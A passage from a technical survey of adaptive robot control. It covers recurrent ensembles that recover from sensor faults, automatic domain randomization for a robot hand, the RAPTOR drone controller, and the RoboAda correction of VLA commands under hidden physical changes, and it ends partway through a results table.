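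The detector was also poor at telling heavy torsos apart. Eight statistical methods did little better than chance at separating the torso masses used to define the classes from new masses. This may explain why choosing an expert at random was surprisingly competitive when the torso was heavy.

### Learning from a consensus after a sensor fails

A broken sensor is a different problem because it doesn't change the right command for the robot's true state, so some part of the controller may still produce that command. In *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026) build a controller from several recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs. Each network receives a different random selection of the sensors, so a fault in one sensor leaves some networks unaffected.

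Every network outputs a command and a variance that expresses its uncertainty. The controller combines these outputs one after another, moving the combined command towards each new one by the fraction

combined variance / (combined variance + new variance)

Suppose a reliable network outputs a command of 2 with variance 1, and an unreliable one outputs 10 with variance 9. The unreliable network gets a weight of 1/10, so the combined command is 2.8. This command is the training target for all the networks, so no demonstrator is needed. The networks update after every step, and the training updates give more weight to the uncertain ones.

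The consensus can be wrong. If the variances in the example are swapped, the confused network has the smaller variance and the combined command becomes 9.2. Training would then pull the healthy network towards that wrong command.

Lemmel and colleagues tested something close to this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They added a constant error of 0.1 to the reading of one leg angle, and none of the ensembles could walk without further training. When each network received a random 50 or 70 per cent of the sensor readings, training on the consensus restored nearly the original performance over 100 episodes. When all the networks received every reading, including the faulty one, the ensemble did not recover. Agreement among networks is evidence that a command is correct only if some of them are unaffected by the fault.

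The successful recoveries are not fully explained either. Since the robot could not walk without further training, the consensus must have been poor at the start, even though some networks did not receive the faulty reading. It may have been just good enough to gradually improve the affected networks. It is hard to judge from three runs per ensemble how often this would fail.

In another test, a leg-angle reading was stuck at zero, and the ensemble with half the readings hidden partly recovered. When noise in two readings slowly increased, a simulated HalfCheetah ran farther before collapsing if it continued training than if it did not.

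Lemmel and colleagues did not test several complete sensor failures at once, which would be much harder to handle. If each of ten networks receives each sensor's reading with probability one half, the chance that all ten depend on one particular sensor is 0.1 per cent. With three broken sensors, the chance that every network receives at least one of their readings rises to 26 per cent.

A payload would also defeat the method, but for a different reason. All the sensors would still be correct, and every network would have learned its commands on a robot without the load. Hiding some readings from each network would not protect any of them from this problem, so the networks could output nearly identical commands that are all too weak.

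## One controller for many bodies: a robot hand and ten quadrotors

RMA, Neural-Fly and ARCADE each have a separate component that estimates the hidden conditions. A recurrent policy can learn to estimate them without one, using its memory of earlier steps. An early example is OpenAI's 2019 robot hand, which turned the faces of a Rubik's Cube. RAPTOR, a drone controller from 2025, used the same approach to fly ten real quadrotors with a much smaller network.

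At each step, a recurrent network updates a list of numbers m, its memory, from the latest observation o, and computes its command from the result:

m_t = g(m_{t−1}, o_t)

a_t = π(m_t)

As with the estimate in RMA, training alone determines what m contains. For example, if a large cube needs a wider grip than a small one, a network that stores evidence of the cube's size will drop fewer cubes and collect more reward. Imitation has the same effect if the demonstrator's commands depend on the size. In this process, called implicit system identification, the network learns to store physical properties that do not appear in the training objective.

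### A training range that widens itself

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a policy for a five-fingered hand with 20 motorized joints entirely in simulation. An ordinary solver program works out which faces to turn. The policy only has to make two kinds of movement, turning the top face by 90 degrees and flipping the whole cube to bring another face to the top.

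A Rubik's Cube is hard to simulate accurately, so the policy has to cope with a wide range of physical parameters. Engineers usually choose the ranges for domain randomization by hand. Automatic domain randomization (ADR) sets them during training. Every parameter starts at a single value, based on measurements of the real hand, and the algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Pick one parameter and fix it at the upper or lower end of its current range. Draw all the others at random from their ranges.
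2. Run the policy and count its successful movements.
3. After enough runs at that end of the range, average the counts. If the average is above a high threshold, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move it inwards.

Other runs draw all the parameters at random and are used only for training. By the end, the simulated cube measured between 49 and 66 mm and weighed between 36 and 158 grams, and gravity varied from 6 to 14 m/s². Each test holds only one parameter at its limit, so ADR does not directly check whether the policy works when several are extreme at once.

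Akkaya and colleagues compared ADR with hand-chosen ranges on the simpler task of turning a plain block. Each policy trained for nearly 14 days. On the real hand, the ADR policy then averaged 13.3 successful turns in a row, and the policy trained with hand-chosen ranges averaged 2.7. Nobody had retuned the hand-chosen ranges since an earlier version of the hardware, so the result mainly shows that ADR saves this retuning. With longer training and wider ranges, the ADR policy's average rose to 32 turns out of a possible 50.

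### Erasing the memory, locking a joint

To test whether the policy used its memory to adapt, Akkaya and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 cube flips. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than the later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. This alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because each trial began with the cube in a random and possibly awkward position.

They then erased the policy's memory after the 10th and 30th flips. The flip after each erasure took clearly longer, and the times then fell again. The hand and cube had not changed, so the earlier speed must have depended on the contents of the memory. In another version, they kept the memory but drew new physical parameters at the same points. The flips slowed down again, and this time the policy also failed more often, probably because it was still acting on evidence about the old conditions, which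 can be worse than having no evidence.

Locking a random joint caused a sudden rise in failures, which then gradually became rarer. The policy still performed slightly worse than in trials where the joint was locked from the start, and even in those trials it performed worse than with an intact hand. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy's memory may have become fixed on what it had stored earlier, or that the policy had ten fewer flips from which to learn about the locked joint.

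The memory could have held the cube's recent motion rather than its physical properties, and erasing it does not show which. So the researchers trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict from the memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. The probe did little better than guessing at the start of a trial, but within seconds it was right more than 80 per cent of the time. For the cube's mass, the probe's accuracy stayed between 50 and 60 per cent. Akkaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because the policy flips the cube slowly and mass matters little. The policy for the plain block, which tosses the block around, stored more information about mass.

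### Two full scrambles in ten trials

On the real hand, the researchers had each policy scramble a solved cube, which is as hard for the fingers as solving a scrambled one and easier to set up. The scramble took 43 movements (26 face turns and 17 flips). Each policy had ten trials.

| Training | Face angles measured by | Average movements | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
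| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, several months | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy therefore completed the scramble twice, and only with a cube that had built-in sensors to measure its face angles. Most positions of a Rubik's Cube need fewer than 26 turns, so the policy would succeed more often on an average cube. Training for the cube task used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

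The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together, threw a blanket over the hand and cube, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several turns and flips in each test. The researchers did not measure success rates for these tests, and it is unknown how much the memory contributed.

### A thousand teachers for one student

In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) first tried to train a single recurrent drone policy by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done for the hand, but saw no sign that the training would converge. They then divided it into two phases.

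The first phase generates 1,000 simulated quadrotors with masses from 20 grams to 5 kg and a maximum thrust of 1.5 to 5 times their weight. Other properties vary in plausible combinations, so a heavy quadrotor also has long arms. Reinforcement learning then trains a separate teacher policy for each quadrotor. A teacher needs no memory, because it flies only one quadrotor and the simulator gives it the motor speeds. All 1,000 teachers learned to fly well, and training them took a total of about 34 hours on a laptop.

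In the second phase, one student learns to imitate all the teachers. It flies each simulated quadrotor in turn, and that quadrotor's teacher supplies the correct command at each step. Apart from a short warm-up, the student learns only from its own flights, for the same reason as in DAgger. It gets no information about which quadrotor it is flying, so it can match the teacher only by inferring the relevant properties from how the quadrotor moves. This phase took 1.9 hours.

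The student receives 22 numbers, which describe the drone's position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation, and the student's previous command. It has a memory of 16 numbers and outputs four motor commands. The network has 2,084 parameters and uses less than a tenth of the processor's capacity, even on the smallest drones.

A simplified example shows how flight reveals the body. Let r be the ratio of maximum thrust to weight, and u the commanded share of maximum thrust. A level drone then accelerates upwards at

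a = (u·r − 1)·g

At u = 0.5, a drone with r = 2 hovers, while one with r = 4 accelerates at 9.8 m/s² and gains about 10 cm/s in a hundredth of a second. r can therefore be calculated from the previous command and the change in velocity.

A single noisy reading is not enough, so the network has to combine many. RAPTOR uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which updates each number in the memory by the rule

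new value = (1 − k)·old value + k·candidate

This has the same form as the load estimate for the drone that dropped its load, except that k was fixed there. A GRU recalculates k at every step from the inputs and the memory, so in principle it can hold an estimate steady for minutes and still replace it quickly when the motion no longer fits it.

Eschmann and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the memory's numbers predicts r, which ranges from 1.5 to 5, with a typical error of about 0.2. The prediction quickly becomes roughly right and keeps improving during the flight. They tested this on new flights of the 1,000 training quadrotors, so the result does not show how well the memory represents an unfamiliar body.

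### From 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms

The real tests covered ten quadrotors with different motors, frames and flight software. Several conditions differed from those in training.

| Condition | Training | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 20 g–5 kg | 32 g–2.4 kg |
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | 1.5–5 | About 1.75–3.9 on the real drones with known values; 12 in a simulator |
| Propellers | Four alike | Two-blade and three-blade mixed |
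| Frame | Rigid | One drone with a flexible frame |
| Length of flight | 5 seconds | Several minutes |

The root-mean-square position error averaged 20 cm on a figure-eight that took 5.5 seconds per lap. On one small drone, the Crazyflie, the error was 19 cm, compared with 17 cm for a policy trained for that drone, so the dedicated policy had only a small advantage on this path.

The figure of 2.4 kg comes from a drone of about 1.2 kg carrying 1.2 kg of water in bottles. The drone could hover with this load, and it could also follow a path with half the load. Doubling the weight would cut its thrust-to-weight ratio from about 3.2 to 1.6, close to the minimum used in training, which leaves little spare thrust for manoeuvres. The same type of drone also flew at up to 10 m/s in an outdoor wind of about 7 m/s.

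Eschmann and colleagues replaced one, two and then three of a drone's two-blade propellers with three-blade ones, and it still followed its path. They struck a hovering drone from below so hard that it tilted by more than 90 degrees, and it recovered after losing some height. When they rested a tool on a flying drone, it returned to its original height. Training never changed a drone's mass during a flight, but it included random external forces, and a resting tool acts much like one. They also switched the policy on in mid-air, with an empty memory, while a drone was moving at 4.5 m/s, and it brought the drone to a hover. They show these disturbance tests on video but give no success rates.

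The researchers tested a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12 only in simulation. The drone stayed stable and followed fast paths, but with a substantial height error. Perhaps the memory cannot represent a ratio far above 5. A drone with a ratio of 5 hovers at 20 per cent of its maximum thrust, and one with a ratio of 12 at about 8 per cent. If the policy starts from 20 per cent, the drone has to rise well above its target before the height correction reduces the thrust enough, much like the lifting axis set for the wrong payload. When the researchers capped the ratio at 5, the drone followed its path very accurately.

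### Misleading evidence about the body

RAPTOR relies heavily on velocity readings to identify the drone. The drones that took their velocity straight from the motion-capture cameras slowly bobbed up and down. Delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds in simulation caused the same oscillation. Late readings pair each command with the effect of an earlier one, so the policy wrongly estimates what its commands do. Correcting the velocity with accelerometer data greatly reduced the oscillation.

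A moving target can also mislead the policy, because the policy receives the drone's position and velocity relative to the target. If the target's velocity suddenly changes by 1 m/s, the drone seems to have accelerated at 100 m/s² for a hundredth of a second. Even a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 5 can accelerate upwards at only 39 m/s², so the policy may mistake the drone for a much more powerful one. To prevent this, Eschmann and colleagues had the student follow randomly moving targets in half of its training flights, but those targets moved smoothly and hardly ever jumped.

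All of RAPTOR's simulated drones also had the same symmetrical layout, with four upright motors at the corners of an X, so the effect of a command could vary in strength and delay but never in direction. Konstantaropoulos, Rehberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment-conditioned Generalist Control for Multirotor Aerial Robots*, removed this restriction by placing and tilting the motors almost arbitrarily. In simulation, a recurrent policy without a description of the body completed a course with only 58 per cent of the four-rotor drones and 38 per cent of the six-rotor ones. The success rates rose to 80 and 85 per cent when the policy also received a matrix describing how each motor accelerates the body. When the policy doesn't know the motor directions, its first commands may tip the drone over before it has any useful evidence in memory. But Konstantaropoulos and colleagues trained their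 policies by reinforcement learning for five minutes, so a student with 1,000 teachers might have done better.

### MAVEN: racing at an unknown weight

RAPTOR follows a given path. In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) train a drone to fly through a series of waypoints as fast as possible, choosing its own path. The best path depends on the drone's weight, because a heavy drone has to brake earlier for a sharp turn.

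MAVEN uses a separate encoder instead of recurrent memory. The encoder processes recent steps one at a time, each consisting of an observation, a command, a reward and the next observation. For each step, it outputs an estimate of six latent numbers and the estimate's variance. It then combines the estimates, giving more weight to those with low variance, and the order of the steps doesn't affect the result. Training the encoder to predict the next change in position and the reward makes the six numbers informative.

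The researchers trained MAVEN on masses from 250 to 500 grams and compared it in simulation with two kinds of policy that use no history: a single domain-randomized policy trained on the same range of masses, and specialists each trained for one mass. The table gives flight times on a course with a sharp reversal.

| Mass | Specialist for that mass | Randomized policy | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260 g | 1.54 s | 2.63 s | 1.56 s |
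| 330 g | 1.67 s | 2.53 s | 1.67 s |
| 440 g | 1.78 s | 1.85 s | 1.79 s |
| 550 g | 2.12 s | 3.07 s | 2.13 s |

MAVEN was within 0.02 seconds of the specialist for each mass, even at 550 grams, which is 10 per cent above the maximum it trained on. The specialists did badly at other masses, and those for 260, 330 and 440 grams all crashed at 550. The randomized policy was nearly as fast as the specialist at 440 grams but took detours at the other masses, as one would expect of a compromise that happens to suit one mass.

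In further simulations, one of the four rotors lost part of its thrust. The randomized policy still completed more than 96 per cent of the courses at losses of up to 45 per cent, which were within the training range. At a loss of 60 per cent, beyond that range, it completed 31 per cent, while MAVEN completed more than 70 per cent. MAVEN's inference of the fault therefore improved reliability mainly when the fault was worse than those in training.

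A real drone flew the same course three times without landing, taking 2.68 seconds at 330 grams, 3.22 seconds at 440 grams and 3.52 seconds at 550 grams. The researchers attached the extra weight with magnets while the drone hovered between runs. This gave the encoder time to receive new data before the next fast manoeuvre, so the test does not show how MAVEN would react to a change mid-turn. Zhou, Cao and colleagues did not test RAPTOR or any other policy with a memory, so their results support using history but do not show that a separate encoder is better than a memory.

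### An estimate that nobody can read

The eight numbers in RMA's estimate have no physical meaning either, but engineers know where in the controller the estimate is. They can hold it fixed, replace it with the teacher's version or, as in GRAM, check how uncertain it is. RAPTOR's 16 numbers mix the properties of the body with whatever else the policy needs from recent motion, so nobody can correct the estimate of the body without disturbing the rest. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) argues more generally that hidden adaptation is hard to audit and that explicit estimates make errors easier to trace.

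A probe like the one for RAPTOR's thrust-to-weight ratio is a partial remedy. It runs alongside the policy without affecting the flight. But engineers fit it to simulated flights within the training range, so it may be wrong outside that range. For example, if the target suddenly jumps, the probe might indicate powerful motors even though the drone has not changed. A probe also cannot establish that the policy uses the information the probe finds.

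Good performance does not prove that a policy has identified its body. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained networks on small artificial tasks with a known hidden state and checked whether their memories stored it. Most networks that failed to store the state earned little reward, but a few earned a high reward.

In *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL*, Castan and Olivarez-Mendez (2026) simulated a floating platform with eight thrusters, some of them weak, dead or stuck open. During training, only the critic received the true faults. With four faulty thrusters, a recurrent policy reached its target in 70.2 per cent of runs, and a policy without memory reached it in 66.4 per cent. Recurrent policies whose critic lacked the fault information succeeded in at most 4 per cent of runs. The policy without memory cannot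 accumulate evidence about the faults, so it must have learned reactions that work for most of them. Similar reactions could partly explain how RAPTOR recovers from wind and blows. Erasing RAPTOR's memory in flight, as Akkaya and colleagues did with their own controller in simulation, would help show how much its recoveries depend on memory.

Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also measured how much using a readable estimate lowers the success rate. They trained a network to output the condition of every thruster from the last 32 observations, and gave this output to a policy without recurrent memory. This policy succeeded 11 percentage points less often than the recurrent policy, partly because it lacked that memory. When they left the estimating network untrained, so that its output meant nothing to a reader, the policy succeeded in 64.4 per cent of runs. Making the output readable therefore lowered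 the success rate by about 5 points.

If RAPTOR's memory holds a wrong estimate, an engineer could still erase it. The mid-air activation suggests that a drone can survive this, but the policy does not indicate when to do it, so for now the pilot has to decide. RAPTOR is available as an experimental module for PX4, an open-source flight control program. The documentation page *RAPTOR* reports no crashes but recommends a spring-loaded switch for the first flights, so that the drone returns to its conventional controller as soon as the pilot lets go.

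## Robot arms under loads the camera cannot show: RoboAda

RAPTOR infers what kind of drone it is flying from the drone's motion. Many recent policies for robot arms have no comparable record of the arm's motion. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained policy that turns camera images and a verbal instruction into robot commands. A world action model does this too, and also predicts how the scene will change. Both usually output an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, and the robot carries out part or all of it before the policy receives new images.

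A camera image doesn't show whether a mug is full, a block is made of iron or a joint is worn. The policy usually receives the current images, the arm's current position and the instruction, but not its previous commands, so it cannot compare a command with the motion that followed. If the arm moves only half as far as commanded, the policy plans the next chunk of actions from wherever the arm ended up, and the arm falls short again.

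RoboAda, a 2026 method, keeps such a policy's parameters fixed after training and corrects its commands before they reach the arm.

### What hidden physics costs

In *RoboTwin-Phys*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested five large policies on 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They varied 13 properties at random between episodes. Object mass ranged from an eighth to four times normal, friction from 0.01 to 1.25, and joint damping in the arms from half to three times normal. The table gives success rates, including those of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence.

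| Policy | Standard scene | Looks and layout varied | Physical conditions varied too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.9% | 91.8% | 44.2% |
| Motus | 88.7% | 87.0% | 39.6% |
| FACT | 88.4% | 86.6% | 39.1% |
| Galaxea-VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% | 37.8% |
| π0.5 | 82.7% | 76.8% | 31.6% |

Changing the looks and layout cost at most 6 points. Changing the physical conditions as well cost a further 45 to 55.

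Visible changes account for part of that. Several of the 13 properties can be seen: the table could be up to 8 cm lower and slightly tilted, objects could be up to 15 per cent smaller, and the camera could move by up to 10 cm or turn by up to 10 degrees. Zhang, Ye and colleagues give results only for all 13 together. In those tests, π0.5 still shook a bottle in 87 per cent of episodes, but it never moved a stapler onto its pad. Placing an object takes more accuracy than shaking one, and a displaced camera could reduce that accuracy as easily as a changed weight could.

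*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that does not vary mass, friction, stiffness or damping, gives an idea of how much the camera can matter. It builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single arm, on which many policies now succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. It applies 22 kinds of change before a task starts, such as a different object colour, and 20 kinds during the task, such as moving the target while the gripper approaches. It imitates some faults by forcing their outcome, such as holding the gripper open on the first attempt to produce a failed grasp. The developers reviewed test runs of all 1,648 combinations of task and change in six rounds, and corrected or removed any that no longer made sense.

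On this benchmark, π0.5 succeeded in 93.3 per cent of unchanged episodes, 92.5 per cent with a different object colour and 94.2 per cent with a different table texture. It never succeeded with a fixed error in the camera's position or angle. With a lasting change in the timing of the commands, which no image shows, it succeeded in 0.8 per cent of episodes, and 15 of the 17 policies tested succeeded in at most 5 per cent. Colours and textures therefore have little effect on these policies, but the camera's position can affect success as much as a hidden fault does, and it may account for part of the drop on RoboTwin-Phys.

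### Wear and load, joint by joint

*Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents RoboStress, a benchmark that isolates hidden context variables. It changes only how a simulated arm carries out its commands and keeps the scene, camera and instruction the same.

Earlier robustness tests added random noise to the commanded motion of the hand. Real errors depend on each joint's posture and recent movement, so Lee and colleagues apply four standard mechanical models to individual joints. Friction is strongest near standstill, so a small command may not move a joint at all. An error in gravity compensation adds a torque that depends on the arm's posture. Compliance makes a joint bend under load like a damped spring. Backlash is a gap between gear teeth, and each time the motor reverses direction, it has to cross this gap before the arm follows. At the most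 severe setting, the gap in the larger joints is about 1.5 degrees, or 1.3 cm of lost motion for a hand half a metre from the joint.

Seven scenarios combine these effects. One imitates a heavy load by increasing the gravity error and the compliance while the gripper holds an object. Two imitate a robot that warms up during the task, and four imitate worn gears or bearings. These hidden faults alone cut π0.5's success from 97.0 per cent to an average of 49.1 per cent, though the size of the loss depends on the severities that Lee and colleagues chose. They compared only the load model with a real arm, which carried a bowl with 1 kg of weights. The model matched the arm well, but they had first adjusted it to fit that arm's errors. The match therefore shows that the model can reproduce such errors, but not that the benchmark's standard settings are typical.

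### From motion to a corrected command

In *RoboAda*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) assume that under such faults the policy's plan is usually still right and only the commands need to change.

Even a healthy arm lags behind its commands, so the difference between its commanded and actual motion does not come only from faults. In Lee and colleagues' simulation without faults, this difference was about 23 per cent as large as the command itself. When they tried to correct for faults by adding the average difference from each chunk of commands to the next chunk, the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 41.7 to 23.6 per cent across the seven scenarios.

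RoboAda instead compares the arm with the nominal robot. A small network, trained on the nominal robot's movements, receives the arm's measured positions q around step s. It outputs the command that would have made the nominal robot move that way:

ν(s) = h(q(s−1), …, q(s+2))

On a healthy arm, ν is about equal to x, the command sent to the arm. If the arm moves half as far as it should, ν is about half of x. Every step therefore provides a pair (x, ν) that describes how the arm responds, without requiring a reward or a demonstrator.

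For each of the hand's six directions of movement and rotation, three hypotheses compete to explain these pairs:

1. The arm is unchanged: ν = x.
2. The arm scales and shifts every command: ν = a·x + b.
3. The shift depends on the arm's state, as when a load appears at the moment of grasping: ν = a·x + b(state).

RoboAda fits a and b by Bayesian linear regression, as ARCADE fits its weights, and gives older chunks less influence. Before it uses new values of ν for fitting, it checks how well each hypothesis predicted them and updates a score L:

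new L = 0.6·(old L) + 0.25·(log-likelihood of the new values)

The weight w of each hypothesis is proportional to e^L. A flexible hypothesis can fit past noise closely, but it gains weight only if it also predicts the next values.

RoboAda then chooses the command with the smallest expected squared error, given the planned motion p. Apart from a covariance term, this command is

x = Σ w·a·(p − b) / Σ w·(a² + v)

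where the sums run over the three hypotheses and v is the variance of a. For an unchanged arm, a is 1, and b and v are 0.

### An arm that moves half as far as commanded

Suppose the policy plans a motion of 1 cm per step and the arm moves only half as far as commanded. To keep the arithmetic short, consider only the first two hypotheses, with chunks of 16 steps and a typical error of 0.5 cm in each ν. Assume that after one chunk, the estimate of a under the second hypothesis is 0.5, with no remaining uncertainty.

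RoboAda sends the first chunk as planned. At this point both hypotheses still describe a healthy arm, so neither predicts better than the other. Their weights are therefore equal for the second chunk, and the command is

x = (0.5·1 + 0.5·0.5) / (0.5·1² + 0.5·0.5²) = 1.2 cm

A healthy arm would need a command of 1 cm and a half-strength arm 2 cm, so a plain average would be 1.5 cm. The formula gives less because the same command error moves a healthy arm twice as far off target as a half-strength one.

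During the second chunk, the first hypothesis predicts ν = 1.2 and the second predicts 0.6. The measured values scatter around 0.6, so the weights shift toward the second hypothesis.

| Chunk | Weight on half strength | Command | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not yet fitted | 1.00 cm | 0.50 cm |
| 2 | 50% | 1.20 cm | 0.60 cm |
| 3 | 95% | 1.82 cm | 0.91 cm |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 2.00 cm | 1.00 cm |

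Uncertainty about the gain a would make the correction even smaller. With a = 0.5 ± 0.25, the command would be 1.6 cm instead of 2 cm, even with all the weight on the second hypothesis.

In the simulated tests, the fitted gain reached its true value of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 within four to six chunks. A payload showed up as a downward offset that began once the arm held the object. A softened controller showed up as a lower gain, much as a weak motor would. RoboAda can correct the motion without identifying the faulty part, as with the worn motor on the lifting axis.

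Zhang, Jin and colleagues used no data from a changed robot, but they tuned RoboAda's starting uncertainties and the features the third hypothesis depends on using synthetic robots. These had gains from 0.25 to 1.6 and offsets of up to 0.2, and the command gains and offsets in the tests lie within these ranges. Regression can also follow values outside them, but the tests give little evidence of how far outside.

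### Five policies, eleven hidden changes

The main test applied eleven hidden changes to LIBERO's simulated arm. They included commands cut to 30 or 50 per cent of their size, a controller with 15 per cent of its normal stiffness, commands that arrived six steps late, a 35-newton load on the hand whenever it held an object, and two weakened joints. Each of five policies ran 4,400 pairs of episodes, with one episode in each pair using RoboAda and the other not. In separate tests, Zhang, Jin and colleagues recreated RoboStress's friction and gravity faults and made objects 100 times heavier. The table gives success rates without and with RoboAda.

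| Policy | Eleven changes | Joint faults | Objects 100 times heavier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 25.1% → 73.2% | 38.3% → 75.3% | 58.0% → 76.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 23.5% → 51.9% | 25.7% → 46.8% | 55.3% → 64.5% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 55.7% | 38.3% → 61.3% | 60.3% → 73.8% |
| π0.5 | 35.0% → 71.2% | 45.7% → 75.7% | 63.0% → 72.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 26.8% → 62.3% | 33.7% → 66.3% | 58.5% → 75.0% |
| Average | 27.8% → 62.9% | 36.3% → 65.1% | 59.0% → 72.4% |

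All five policies used the same settings and the same inverse model, which was trained only on Cosmos Policy's movements. For changes that amount to a gain or an offset, RoboAda raised success from 29.2 to 77.9 per cent, close to the 82.9 per cent reached by a version that received the true values. RoboAda also helped when the scene or the instruction changed together with the physics. On LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with altered lighting, cameras, layouts and wording, average success under four of the hidden changes rose from 21.1 to 52.0 per cent. On the two-armed RoboTwin robot, Fast-WAM succeeded 24.9 per cent of the time when the arm joints were offset by a few degrees, and RoboAda raised this to 78.8 per cent.

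Making the objects 100 times heavier was less extreme than it sounds because LIBERO's movable objects weigh only 5 to 136 grams. A typical one went from 23 grams to 2.3 kg. In a pilot test, objects 20 times heavier had made no difference. RoboAda helped most in tasks that lift an object into a basket, where average success rose from 49.2 to 83.8 per cent. It lowered success from 96 to 87 per cent in one group of tasks that π0.5 handled well despite the weight. With objects 200 times heavier, Cosmos Policy improved only from 36.8 to 45.0 per cent, perhaps because larger commands cannot help once an object slips out of the gripper.

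### Noise, and an arm that has not changed

A method that corrects every error it measures will also respond to random ones. To test whether the competition between hypotheses prevents this, Zhang, Jin and colleagues ran Cosmos Policy with a single hypothesis at a time. The tests covered the eleven hidden changes, random noise in the commands, and a single sideways push of 200 newtons.

| Disturbance | Frozen policy | Scale and shift only | State-dependent shift only | All three hypotheses |
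|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven changes | 26.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 75.6% |
| Random noise | 58.9% | 50.9% | 31.2% | 62.8% |
| One push | 44.0% | 48.7% | 23.5% | 61.0% |

For lasting changes, the state-dependent hypothesis alone does slightly better than all three hypotheses competing. The competition helps in the other two rows, where a single flexible hypothesis fits the noise and passes it on to the commands. When all three compete, their weights stay close to equal under noise, and the corrections stay small.

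When nothing had changed, RoboAda left the success rates of Cosmos Policy and OpenVLA-OFT at 95.0 and 97.5 per cent, but lowered π0.5's from 96.3 to 93.8 per cent and Fast-WAM's from 86.3 to 82.5 per cent. An operator who expects faults to be rare would have to weigh these losses against the gains.

### Rival methods

Engineers can also try to make the policy itself robust, as RobustVLA does by retraining a VLA against worst-case disturbances of its commands. Starting from π0, RobustVLA reached 56.1 per cent under lasting offsets, compared with 83.0 per cent for RoboAda, and 51.5 per cent under random noise, compared with 54.3 per cent. It did better than RoboAda on the single push, with 40.8 per cent to 34.8 per cent, probably because the push was over before RoboAda could gather evidence about it. On the full RoboStress scenarios, Lee and colleagues found that RobustVLA hardly helped π0.5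 and lowered π0's score by 3 points.

Other methods use test-time adaptation, adjusting the system during use with the data it gathers. Zhang, Jin and colleagues compared seven of them with RoboAda on Cosmos Policy, under seven of the eleven hidden changes. The table omits one competing method, which ranked between ALRA and the RMA-style version, and shows the three best of the rest.

| Method | Hidden changes | No change |
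|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 33.0% | 95.0% |
| RMA-style latent estimate | 44.8% | 90.0% |
| ALRA, a scale-and-shift correction learned by gradient steps | 46.8% | 95.0% |
| GrBAL | 52.3% | 81.3% |
| RoboAda | 69.6% | 95.0% |

GrBAL adjusts its model whether or not anything has changed, which may explain why it performs so much worse on a healthy arm. It was much closer to RoboAda under the joint faults, with 68.7 per cent against RoboAda's 75.3 per cent, and did better than RoboAda when friction and gravity errors occurred together, with 62.5 per cent against 55.0 per cent.

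None of the seven competing methods was designed for a frozen policy that outputs chunks, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues rebuilt them all to use RoboAda's values of ν and trained their learned parts on the same data. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the adaptation rules, but not a ranking of the original systems. RMA, for instance, normally trains the policy and its latent input together, but the policy here had never received such an input.

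### When the predicted images are wrong

RoboAda uses the arm's position readings as evidence. A world action model offers another source because it predicts the camera images at the end of each chunk. For example, when the commands were at half strength, the arm covered only half the motion that Cosmos Policy had predicted.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues measured how well the gap between prediction and outcome separates changed episodes from normal ones. Their measure, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen changed episode has a larger gap than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.97 to 1.00 for weakened commands, a softer controller, outside forces, delays of at least four steps and offsets of at least 0.05. It was only 0.78 to 0.83 for payloads, because a payload has no effect until the arm grasps the object.

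### Faults that a different command cannot undo

Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested RoboAda only in simulation, and they name a real robot as the next step. They list other limits too. RoboAda changes how the arm carries out a plan but not the plan itself, so it cannot correct a misread scene or instruction. It can undo an effect only if a different command would do so. It limits the size of its corrections but has no proof of stability.

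It also depends on accurate position readings. A simulator reports the arm's true position. On a real arm, the sensor may sit on the motor's side of the gears, where it would miss backlash and bending. The rebuilt RoboStress faults included neither.

RoboAda also risks increasing its commands when an arm presses against a cupboard door or a person, because the arm then moves less than commanded, as a weak arm would. The two-armed version discards steps on which an arm doesn't move at all, but not steps on which it moves too little. A real installation would therefore need a separate limit on contact force.

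### Two real arms

The closest evidence from hardware comes from Lee and colleagues, whose own method, self-compensating VLA, adjusts the policy instead of its commands. After each chunk, it subtracts the measured error from the command and trains the policy towards the result:

target = command − (motion − command)

Only the added parameters change, and they make up less than 0.1 per cent of π0's total. For an arm at half strength, the target is always 1.5 times the latest command, so the target keeps growing as the policy follows it. RoboAda's target is the fixed plan, so its command settles at twice the planned motion. Lee and colleagues limit the growth by penalising changes to the parameters. Without this penalty, π0's average success on RoboStress fell by 2.4 points.

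RoboAda was tested on two Piper arms, one new and one used for a year. The tasks were to put a bowl on a plate from three starting places and to open a drawer, with 25 attempts at each.

| Policy and arm | Unadapted | RobustVLA | Self-compensating |
|---|---|---|---|
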